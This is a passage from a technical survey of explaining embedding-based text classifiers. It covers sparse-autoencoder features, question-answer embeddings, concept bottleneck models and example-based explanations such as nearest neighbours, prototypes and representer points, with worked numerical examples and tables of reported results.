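To get SHAP scores, the analyst subtracts each concept's average contribution from its contribution for this text. Suppose the average activation is 0.5 for food and 0.2 for damage, and the residual contributes nothing on average. The average output is then 0.1 + 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.75. The SHAP scores are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for food, −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 for damage and 0.4 for the residual. They add up to 2.25, the difference between this text's output and the average output. Most features are inactive in most texts, so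 their averages are close to zero and their SHAP scores are nearly the same as their contributions.

The residual doesn't correspond to a named concept, so 0.4 of the output remains unexplained. This hardly matters if the filter accepts reviews that score above 1, because the base and the two concepts already reach 2.6. But if the filter accepts only reviews above 2.8, this one passes only because of the residual, and an explanation that listed just the concepts would hide that. The analyst can always compute the residual's contribution, $w\cdot r$, by subtracting everything else from the output, and show it on its own line.

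The residual's contribution can be large even when the reconstruction is good. Training shortens $r$ whatever its direction, but the head responds only to the part of $r$ that lies along its weights $w$. If the autoencoder leaves 14 percent of the variance unexplained, the residual is typically about 37 percent as long as the embedding's distance from the average, because $\sqrt{0.14}\approx 0.37$. A residual of that length could contribute more than any single concept if it pointed along $w$.

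With a non-linear head, the output no longer splits into separate products. SHAP can still treat the activations and the residual as features, but 30 active concepts and a residual have about two billion subsets, so SHAP has to sample them. Removing a concept also means subtracting $c_kd_k$ from the embedding, which may again produce a vector that doesn't correspond to any text.

### SAEfarer: features of a news classifier

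Many researchers apply the autoencoder to the vectors of single tokens instead of the finished embedding. This lets them see which words activate a feature, but they then have to combine the activations across the text. If the encoder averages its final token vectors, averaging the activations keeps the equation above exact. The tools described here take the maximum instead. A feature that activates on only one token out of 100, with a value of 4, then counts as 4 instead of 0.04, so a single mention can still be detected. But the features' contributions no longer add up to the original head's output.

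SAEfarer, which Kerrigan and colleagues released in September 2026, works this way. Their example is a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. An autoencoder represents each token's 768 activations with 6,144 features, of which only 8 can be active for any one token. Different tokens activate different features, so a 50-token article could activate up to 400.

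The tool ranks features to help users decide which to examine. For each feature, it builds a confusion matrix, a table of predicted against true classes, from all the articles in which at least one token activates the feature. A user who wants to know why the model mistakes technology news for business news can sort the features by how often that error occurs in the articles that activate them. She can then read the passages that activate the top features most strongly, or type in her own text to test a guess about what a feature means. One feature responded to sports statistics, and the model classified most of the articles that activated it as sports.

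Such a ranking shows correlation, not cause, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a stadium feature is active mainly in articles that also contain match results, it would rank high for sports even if its concept weight were zero and the head relied only on the results. The ranking also ignores how strongly a feature activates, even though weak activations are often less specific. One feature's strongest activations were all on text about the Space Shuttle, while its weaker ones included mentions of an aircraft carrier called Enterprise and the word "shuttled" in a passage unrelated to space.

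In a pilot study, five PhD students who worked on interpretability each explored the news model with the tool for 30 minutes, after some practice. They rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average and generally found the rankings helpful. But some doubted the features, because they couldn't interpret them or couldn't reproduce their behaviour with test sentences. One student said that the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues suggest trying SAEs with other sizes and levels of sparsity, and using newer training methods. The pilot didn't measure whether the students could predict the classifier's output.

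### Detectors built from named features

A developer can also avoid the residual by training a new head that reads only named features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) does this for classifiers that detect whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schools and journals act on the results, so the people affected have an interest in knowing the reasons for them.

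The researchers applied autoencoders at four layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B, giving 65,536 features in total. For each feature, they took the maximum over all tokens in a document. Another language model named each feature from 10 documents and then used the name to predict the feature's strength in 50. They kept only the features whose predicted and actual strengths had a correlation above 0.7. Finally, they trained a logistic regression on these features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

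They built three versions of the detector. In the first, they trained both the language model and the autoencoders on the detection texts. In the second, they trained only the autoencoders further. In the third, they used published autoencoders without changes. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The first column is for texts from the same collection as the training data, and the other two are for test sets meant to measure how well the detectors generalise.

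| Detector | Same collection | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 trained as a detector, no concepts | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Linguistic features such as punctuation and word classes | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Named features, both trained | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Named features, only autoencoders trained | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Named features, nothing trained but the head | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |

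The first version scores only 1.2 points below the opaque detector on familiar texts and is as good or better on the other two sets. The second version does far better on the COLING test set, even though its autoencoders leave 11 to 15 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the first. Low unexplained variance is therefore a poor predictor of how useful the features will be for classification.

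As with Emb-GAM, the explanations hold only for the new classifier. The opaque detector can make different mistakes even when its F1 score is similar.

One detector of AI-written peer reviews relied on double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. It also treated "seem" and "seems" in statements of opinion as signs of a human author. An auditor may object to the double-colon feature because a change in formatting would defeat it, and can remove it from the detector.

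Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the names describe what drives the score. They asked a language model to rewrite a document to remove one named property and leave everything else unchanged, then compared the change in the detector's output with the contribution predicted by the feature's weight. Across features, the correlation was about 0.8 for peer reviews but only 0.41 to 0.62 for general texts, partly because many common features in the general texts respond to punctuation or the ends of sentences, which a rewrite can rarely remove without changing the meaning.

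### Features that describe collections of texts

Jiang and colleagues use the features without a classifier. The language model Llama 3.3 70B processes each document, and an autoencoder with 65,536 features turns the resulting token vectors into one activation per feature, again by taking the maximum over tokens. The feature names then serve as labels for the document. The researchers tested these labels on four tasks.

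To compare collections of texts, the researchers looked for features that were more frequent in one than in the others. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models do. Using language models to make such comparisons directly cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences. The researchers also used the features to search for unexpected correlations, and found patterns that they had planted in 10 of 1,000 texts. A language model that read the same texts missed some of these patterns when the order of the texts changed.

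The other two tasks, clustering and search, show what the features add to ordinary embeddings. Clustering solutions to school maths problems with ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. Using only the features related to reasoning grouped them by how the solution was written. In a search for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned a text that kept repeating itself.

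These results are evidence that many features capture properties a person would recognise, including style that no single word expresses. They don't show that a particular classifier uses those properties, because the features come from Llama and not from the classifier's encoder. The method also takes more computation than ordinary embeddings, and search worked best on texts similar to those used to name the features.

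### Wrong names, gaps and long lists

A feature's name can fit every text in a test and still be wrong. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, a language model will probably name the feature "the word Tom", and the name will get a perfect score. In an informal check, they turned names into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' actual activations. About half of the names were practically perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

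A high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for trained language models with autoencoders for models with random weights. Both received high scores from automatic naming, so they recommend using a random model as a routine control. For a classifier, Dugan and colleagues' rewriting test is a more direct check because it measures the effect on the output.

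A feature can also stay inactive on text it should match. For example, an autoencoder may learn a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". To keep fewer features active, it may then leave the general one off whenever "lion" appears, which researchers call absorption. A reader who sees that the general feature is inactive would wrongly conclude that the text has no word starting with L.

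Even if all the names are right, there may be too many to read. In the detectors for general texts, between 42 and 107 named features contributed to the average decision. Dugan and colleagues chose the penalty on the weights partly to keep this number between about 30 and 100. An explanation that shows only the ten largest contributions is easier to read, but it should then include the sum of the rest, for the same reason that it should include the residual.

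### Different features from the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, raise a more basic objection. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched features between the two autoencoders in each pair to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by the weights that detect it and matching by its direction gave the same partner, both with a similarity of at least 0.7.

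In a preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared the features that autoencoders learned in different training runs. For a small language model and about 33,000 features, 42 percent were shared between runs. For Llama 3 8B and about 131,000 features, 30 percent were. When nine autoencoders were trained for the small model, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these were easy to read, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses some readable concepts. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to a training objective with many local optima, which lets different runs settle in different ones.

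The choice of axes thus returns in a weaker form. Suppose the concept part of the embedding in the earlier example is (2, 1) and the head's weights are (1.5, −0.5). Two runs might describe it like this (values rounded):

| Run | Feature directions | Activations | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | +3.0 and −0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.67 and 1.67 | +1.0 and +1.5 | 2.5 |

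In run A, one concept counts for the class and one counts against it, while in run B both count for it. Even a feature found in both runs can get different scores, because its contribution also depends on which other features are available. The feature shared by these two runs contributes 3.0 in one and 1.0 in the other.

The freedom is smaller than with rotation, because activations can't be negative. A text that contains only the second concept of run A has the vector (0, 1). Run B can't reproduce it, because its first feature would need an activation of −1.33. If the training data include enough such texts, run A reconstructs the data better. Run B does equally well only if, in every text that contains the second concept, the first is at least a third stronger.

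Peng and colleagues assume that every embedding is a sparse sum of certain basic features, and that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. They prove that, under these assumptions, a good autoencoder that is too small for all the features learns the most common ones, and larger ones learn more of them. The proof yields predictions that the researchers could test, but it doesn't show that real embeddings meet these assumptions.

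### How much of the explanation is stable

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two text-embedding models, from Google and Nvidia, with 90 million texts and autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of texts, 26 to 59 percent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for PCA. These figures are the most relevant for classifiers built on embeddings because the autoencoders worked on finished embeddings, not single tokens. They support small autoencoders more than large ones, since the 70 percent that matched is about 2,900 features, or 2 percent of the number in the largest autoencoder.

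A second reply is that the unstable features matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs, under a more lenient matching rule than Paulo and Belrose used. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

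Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. These may matter little when GPT-2 predicts the next word, but a classifier could depend on them. The peer-review detectors, for example, relied heavily on brackets and colons. An analyst who wants to argue that the unstable features are unimportant has to check the contributions $c_k(w\cdot d_k)$ for the head in question.

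Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same region of the space, even though their individual directions differ. An analyst could score that whole region as one feature, as she can a whole embedding, and the score would not depend on the directions chosen within it. But by their measure the region spans roughly 60 percent of the space's dimensions, which is far too much to name as one concept.

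Pooling several runs is more practical. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often. After a little more training, the new autoencoders reconstructed the vectors almost as well as ordinary ones.

More training data helps too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million token vectors. In one series, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2 percent at 5 million vectors to 29 percent at 50 million. Even with the smaller samples, reconstruction was close to that of the autoencoder trained on 500 million, so a developer who checked only reconstruction would not notice how much the features still changed.

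If the encoder changes, the developer needs a new autoencoder. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post, tested nine language models that differed only in their random starting values. An autoencoder trained on one of them failed badly on the others. According to the post, the models' features match only after an unknown rotation.

Another approach uses class labels to guide the features. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder on image embeddings together with a table that assigns each feature to one or more classes. Training rewards the autoencoder for describing an image with features assigned to its class. This makes a class's features easier to find and remove. But it doesn't explain a decision, because a reader who knows only that a feature is "typical of sports" can't learn from it why the classifier predicted "sports".

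## Building embeddings whose dimensions have names

With a sparse autoencoder, a developer finds the features first and names them afterwards, and the names may be wrong. She can instead start with the names by using a question-answer embedding, where each dimension holds the answer to a yes/no question such as "Does the text mention food?" (1 for yes, 0 for no). Because the inputs of the classifier head then have known meanings, both SHAP scores and the head's weights are readable. The choice of axes is also no longer arbitrary, since a rotation would replace the answers with mixtures of answers.

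### Reading a decision from three answers

Suppose the filter for chocolate-bar reviews uses three questions and a linear head with an intercept of −0.5. A customer praises the taste of the bars but complains that the parcel came late, so the embedding of her review is (1, 1, 0). The numbers are invented:

| Question | Weight | Answer | Share of "yes" in the background | Weight × answer | SHAP score |
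|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text describe a taste? | 2.0 | 1 | 0.7 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Does it mention delivery? | −0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Does it mention a battery or cable? | −3.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 |

The output is 2.0 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.0. The average output over the background is 1.4 − 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the SHAP scores add up to the difference. The last two columns differ for the third question. Its product is zero because the answer is no, but its SHAP score is positive because a tenth of the background reviews mention a battery or cable, which lowers the average output.

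A reader can compare each answer with the review. She can also work out that the output would rise to 1.5 if the customer deleted the complaint about delivery and the other answers stayed the same.

SHAP may still combine answers that no text would produce, such as yes to "Is it about tennis?" and no to "Is it about sport?". Training can also still put the weight on either of two questions that nearly always have the same answer.

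### Asking a language model directly

In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced QA-Emb, in which language models write questions and answer them. The researchers used it to predict brain activity in three people who listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a scanner. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, two smaller models answered them for every stretch of ten words, and a linear model predicted the activity from the answers. For one listener, 29 questions were enough to predict the activity slightly better than an established model with 985 features based on word statistics.

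The researchers could interpret the weights and compare some of them with earlier findings. For example, the weights for the question "Does the sentence involve a description of a physical ..." were high in brain areas already known to respond to places.

A language model can still answer wrongly. Benara and colleagues tested several models on 54 collections of texts with known answers. The models were fairly accurate on average, but close to chance on "Is the input about math research?", because they also answered yes for texts from chemistry and other quantitative fields.

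*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) applies the same idea to classifiers. A language model writes a list of yes/no questions to use as features, answers them for each text, and revises the list over several rounds. The head is a logistic regression, whose coefficients give each feature's effect on each class.

### Thousands of questions from clusters

QA-Emb needs one call to a language model for each question about each text. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* that answering 10,000 questions about 8.8 million articles would cost about $245,000, even with a cheap model and 20 questions per prompt. Their method, CQG-MBQA, reduces this to about $41.

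First, an ordinary encoder and a clustering algorithm sort 6.8 million texts into 5,000 groups. For each group, the language model GPT-4o-mini receives 6 texts from the group, 18 from neighbouring groups and 18 from elsewhere, and writes ten questions that should be answered yes for the first 6 texts and no for the other 36. In the paper's example, the group consists of whales and dolphins. "Does it live in water?" would also get a yes for sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" would also get a yes for deer, but "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" separates the group from all the others.

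To filter the questions, the language model answered each one for five texts from the group and five from outside it. A question's quality is the share of yes answers inside the group minus the share outside. A question answered yes for all five texts inside and one of the five outside has a quality of 0.8. The researchers kept up to four of the best questions per group and removed near-duplicates, which left 9,614 questions.

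GPT-4o-mini then answered each question for about 1,000 texts, and a small network for each question learned to predict these answers from the text's embedding. The embeddings came from AnglE, an ordinary encoder that stayed frozen. For a new text, CQG-MBQA runs AnglE once and then the small networks, without further calls to a language model.

### Replacing specific questions with general ones

An embedding with thousands of questions is too long to read, even if each question is clear. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) arranged the questions in four levels. They sorted the texts into 40 large clusters, divided each into five, and repeated the division twice more. They generated questions for the clusters at every level in the same way as CQG-MBQA, so the questions range from general ones for the large clusters to specific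 ones for the small clusters.

They tested each level on text similarity, clustering, and search. The table compares levels 2 to 4 with their own version of CQG-MBQA and with AnglE, from which all the answers are predicted. Higher scores are better, and 100 is the maximum.

| Embedding | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
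| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| CQG-MBQA | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| AnglE | none | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

Level 3 has a quarter as many questions as level 4 and does almost as well on similarity and clustering, but scores about four points lower on search. All the question-based embeddings score well below AnglE, with the largest gap on search. None of the three tasks involves a classifier head, so the table doesn't directly show how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

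Oda and colleagues weigh these scores against what they call cognitive load, the number of questions answered yes for both texts in a pair. A person would have to read all of these questions to see why the texts count as similar. In the original CQG-MBQA experiments, cognitive load averaged 449 questions per pair. Cognitive load rose steeply from level 3 to level 4, so Oda and colleagues consider level 3 the best compromise.

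Despite its name, cognitive load is a count, not a measurement taken from people. Sun, Huang and colleagues also calculated it for a simple embedding that records which tokens a text contains. The average was only 6, although that embedding was much worse at judging similarity. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller evaluation with people is still needed.

The hierarchy also allows shorter explanations. The researchers matched each specific question to the question it most strongly implies in the larger cluster above it. To find the match, they turned the questions into statements and had a language model trained to judge entailment estimate how likely the specific statement is to imply the general one. An explanation then shows the general question in place of the specific ones and counts it only once. This reduced the number of questions counted on all three tasks, especially at the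 deeper levels. Task performance stayed the same because the system still computes with the answers to the specific questions.

The shorter explanation is therefore a summary of the computation, and it can be inaccurate. For two texts about low blood pressure, two general questions replaced four shared specific ones. "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" replaced "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?", but a text about anxiety could get a no for the general question and a yes for the specific one. For many pairs of levels, slightly more than two thirds of the specific questions implied their replacement, according to the entailment model. With a linear head, an analyst could add up the contributions of the specific questions under each general one, but the total would hide any contributions of opposite sign that cancelled out.

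General questions can also be the better choice from the start. When Oda and colleagues compared equal numbers of general and specific questions and counted only confident answers as yes, the general questions did better on similarity. Under that rule, the answer to a specific question was no for almost every text, so it carried little information.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first computes named concepts and then predicts the class from them. A question-answer embedding with a classification head is one example. In other versions, developers train the encoder itself to produce the concepts.

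*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents such models, called CB-LLMs, with 208 to 476 concepts. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and an MPNet encoder scores how similar each text is to each concept. A correction step sets a concept's score to zero for every training text that doesn't belong to the concept's class. The encoder and a concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from them. The table gives accuracy in percent. RoBERTa is an ordinary encoder trained on each task without concepts.

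| Model | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no concepts | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Concepts labelled by Llama 3, on 1,000 texts | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |

With the correction, the concepts reduce accuracy very little. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) also found small differences on AG News. RoBERTa scored 94.8 percent, a CB-LLM 94.5, and two versions of the paper's own model, which learns concepts at several layers and has them named afterwards, 94.4 and 95.1. On a harder task with many overlapping emotions, the version trained end to end did worse than RoBERTa, mainly on rare emotions.

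The correction step can make explanations partly circular, a problem that the accuracy figures don't measure. Suppose "mentions match results" is a concept for the sports class. A business article about a football club may mention match results too, but the correction sets its score for that concept to zero. The dimension therefore measures something closer to "mentions match results and is a sports article", so using it to explain the prediction "sports" partly explains the label by the label itself.

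Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds: a concept's value can carry information about the class that the concept itself doesn't contain, or information about other concepts. The correction causes the first kind. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues had people rate how well the texts that activate a concept most strongly fit its name. These ratings could easily miss the leakage, because the texts that most strongly activate "mentions match results" would probably be sports articles with match results, with or without leakage.

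### When a dimension doesn't deserve its name

CQG-MBQA and the hierarchical version answer each question about a new text with a small network whose only input is the 1,024 numbers of an ordinary, opaque embedding. The explanation correctly describes the head, which multiplies each answer by its weight, but the network's output may not actually answer the question. Half of the training texts for each question came from the cluster that the question was written for. The network for "Does the animal use echolocation?" could therefore do quite well by recognising texts about whales.

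The networks' answers matched GPT-4o-mini's 96 percent of the time on texts they were not trained on. But 88 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers were no, so a network that always output no would have matched 88 percent of the time. When the networks output yes, GPT-4o-mini's answer was also yes only 74 percent of the time. The yes answers matter most because they are the ones a reader sees in an explanation.

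The yes answers could be wrong more often in ordinary use. The networks wrongly output yes for about 4.5 percent of the texts whose correct answer was no. If the correct answer to some question were yes for only 2 percent of a shop's reviews, and this rate stayed the same, fewer than a third of the yes answers would be right. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the test texts came from the same cluster or its neighbours, and texts on unrelated subjects should be easier to reject.

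The predicted answers also inherit the encoder's weaknesses. If adding "not" hardly changes a text's embedding, it will hardly change the predicted answer to "Does the writer recommend the product?" either.

Good performance is no evidence that the names are right. Oda and colleagues got the best task scores when they counted an answer as yes if its predicted probability was at least about 30 percent, but they warn that people may disagree with many of the answers if this threshold is too low. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that learned concepts were only marginally more accurate than the same number of random directions. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), researchers gave the concepts of a bird classifier nonsense names such as "bird pizza" before labelling the training images. In some examples, one or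 two of these concepts were enough for a correct prediction, because the labelling procedure had tied each name to a class.

There are two reasons to expect less leakage from CQG-MBQA. Its networks never see the labels of the classification task, so they can't learn to encode those labels in their outputs, as a CB-LLM can. They also output only 0 or 1. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that training the concepts separately and using yes/no values makes leakage much less likely, but lowers accuracy considerably. Still, thousands of yes/no values together can carry a lot of information about a text, regardless of what they are named.

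### Checking the names

The most direct check is to have people, or a strong language model, answer the questions for a sample of the classifier's own texts. The developer can then calculate how often a predicted yes is right for each question separately, because an average over all the questions would hide the bad ones. She can start with the questions that contribute most to the classifier's decisions.

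*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for leakage. The developer trains one head on the true answers and another on the predicted ones, starting with answers to the questions least related to the class and gradually adding the rest. Suppose the head trained on true answers to questions like "Does the text mention a weekday?" classifies a review's sentiment with an F1 score of 52 percent, and the head trained on predicted answers reaches 70 percent. The predicted answers must then contain information about sentiment that the true answers don't.

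*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a related measure that compares how much information the predicted and the true concepts carry about the class. One model scored almost zero, but only because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the class from the image. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the head uses the named dimensions.

When Ranjbar and colleagues removed the concepts that most supported a "toxic" classification, the predicted probability fell by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.003 when they removed the same number of random concepts. This is good evidence that the classifier relies on those dimensions, but it doesn't show whether their names are accurate. To test the names, the developer can rewrite a text so that only one answer should change, as in the test of the AI-text detectors, and check whether only the matching dimension changes.

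She can also avoid the opaque embedding by using fewer questions and having a language model answer them directly. At the rate Sun, Huang and colleagues estimate, asking 40 questions about each of 100,000 articles would cost about $11. The language model may still misread a text, but it at least sees the question. The remaining loss of accuracy comes from whatever the questions leave out. Opitz and colleagues suggest that question-answer embeddings lag behind ordinary ones because questions that suit every kind of text are hard to find, but a classifier with a single task needs only the questions that matter for that task.

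## Explaining a decision by similar or influential examples

Because developers train encoders for comparing texts, other texts are a natural way to explain a decision based on an embedding. For example, a shop could tell a customer that its filter accepted her review because the review resembles three others of the same product. This explanation doesn't require naming any dimensions, and it doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the embedding space doesn't change distances or dot products.

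The examples can be the text's nearest neighbours, prototypes of a class, the training texts that influenced the decision, or a slightly changed version of the same text that gets another label.

### Nearest neighbours

To find a text's nearest neighbours, an analyst computes its embedding, ranks the training texts by the distance or cosine similarity between their embeddings and this one, and shows the closest few with their labels. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, notes that the labels also indicate how reliable a prediction is. If all ten neighbours are complaints, the prediction "complaint" is more convincing than if only six are.

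Some heads classify a text by a vote among its nearest neighbours, so those neighbours explain the decision completely. Other heads can assign different classes to texts whose embeddings are very close together. For example, the embeddings (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but a linear head with weights (0, 1) scores them 0.1 and −0.1 and so puts them in different classes.

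With a frozen encoder, a review has the same neighbours whether the head predicts its sentiment or its product category, so the neighbours may not reflect what the head has learned. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) trained BERT and its head together to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They looked at pairs that the classifier had wrongly labelled "follows" because the two sentences shared many words. The nearest training pairs in the trained model's embeddings had an average word overlap of 56 percent, which is a clue to the mistake. The nearest pairs in the embeddings of an untuned Sentence-BERT encoder had an average overlap of 39 percent, about the same as random pairs.

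The similarity measure matters too. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the most similar training example belonged to the class the model predicted. When similarity was computed on the last hidden layer, the average was 89 percent for cosine similarity but only 58 percent for the dot product. A dot product grows with the length of an embedding, so a few long embeddings can rank as the most similar to almost every text. If the encoder scales all embeddings to length 1, the two measures give the same ranking.

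The best measure in this test, at 99.6 percent, was the cosine similarity between gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's parameters in training. Such a result would mean little for a two-class logistic regression on a frozen encoder. Ignoring the intercept, the gradient for text $i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,e_i$, where $e_i$ is its embedding, $y_i$ its label (0 or 1) and $p_i$ the predicted probability of class 1. The factor in brackets changes only the gradient's length and sign, so the gradient cosine is the cosine between the embeddings, with its sign flipped if the two texts have different labels. In practice, the analyst gets the nearest text with the predicted label, even if several texts with the other label are closer.

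### Prototypes

An analyst can also compare a text with a few prototypes instead of thousands of training texts. *A Framework for Deductive Semantic Content Analysis at Scale in Science Education* (2025) uses a simple version of this method to sort written responses into categories. For each category, researchers choose several typical responses and average their embeddings. A new response goes to the category whose average has the highest cosine similarity to it. The average usually isn't the embedding of any text, so a reader has to look at the responses that were averaged. If a category contains two very different kinds of response, the average lies between them and may not be similar to either.

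Prototypes for whole texts also work badly when a review praises the visuals and criticises the plot. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) presents ProtoLens, which compares prototypes with parts of a text instead. It cuts the text into short phrases, embeds each one, and finds the passage that best matches each prototype. A logistic regression then predicts the class from the similarities. During training, ProtoLens repeatedly aligns the prototypes with representative training sentences, so a reader can see what each prototype stands for.

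In one positive film review, the passage "some great actors playing these characters" matched a prototype about good acting, with a similarity of 0.73 and a weight of 0.93. In a negative review, "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" matched a prototype about forcing oneself to sit through a film. The second match is doubtful, since someone who enjoyed the film could have written the same words, but a reader can see the match and question it.

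ProtoLens classified 90.3 percent of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 84.6 percent for MPNet. A simple word-count model reached 87.7 percent, so the MPNet baseline was probably weak. On hotel reviews, ProtoLens scored 96.3 percent and MPNet 96.1 percent. As with Emb-GAM, a developer has to adopt ProtoLens as the classifier to get its explanations.

*Prototype Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to text generation. Its model, PRISM, splits the score of each possible next word into contributions from a few prototypes and a residual, and retrieves training passages for each prototype.

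### A score as a sum over training texts

For a linear head, a decision can be divided exactly among the training texts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with a squared penalty on the weights of the last layer. With a frozen encoder and a linear head, training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i,\, w\cdot e_i) + \lambda\,\|w\|^2,$$

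where $L$ is the loss, $n$ the number of training texts and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero. If $L'_i$ is the derivative of text $i$'s loss with respect to its score, this means

$$\frac1n\sum_i L'_i\,e_i + 2\lambda w = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \sum_i \alpha_i e_i \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_i = -\frac{L'_i}{2\lambda n}.$$

The head's weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training embeddings, and the score of a new text with embedding $e$ is

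$$w\cdot e = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(e_i\cdot e).$$

Each training text contributes its weight times its similarity to the new text. The score is the sum of these contributions, plus the intercept if the head has an unpenalized one.

In this invented example, a sentiment classifier reads the review "These bars taste great". The embeddings have length 1, and all other training texts contribute nothing.

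| Training text | Label | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful taste" | praise | 0.9 | 2 | +1.8 |
| "Awful taste" | criticism | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| "Arrived a day early" | praise | 0.1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | | 1.2 |

The score of 1.2 counts as praise. "Awful taste" is quite similar to the new review because both are about taste, but its negative weight makes this similarity count against praise. A list of nearest neighbours would also include "Awful taste", but wouldn't show whether it counted for or against praise.

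For logistic regression, $\alpha_i = (y_i - p_i)/(2\lambda n)$. Texts that the classifier labels correctly and confidently have weights close to zero, while difficult or wrongly labelled texts have large ones, so the weights are useful for checking data. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in an image dataset and then corrected them in order of weight. This order found as many wrong labels as a ranking by influence functions (explained below) and gave a more accurate classifier after retraining.

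The sum needs no background data, but it equals the score only if training reaches the exact minimum. If training stops early, part of the score remains unexplained. For a head trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues suggest training a copy with the penalty to imitate the original's outputs. For one image classifier, the correlation between the copy's outputs and the original's was almost 1.

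With 40,000 training texts, the three largest contributions may make up a tiny part of the score, so an explanation should also give the sum of the rest.

Infinitely many other sets of weights produce exactly the same $w$, because any set of more than 768 embeddings in a 768-dimensional space contains some that are linear combinations of others. The weights of Yeh and colleagues are distinctive because each depends only on how badly the head fits the text it is attached to.

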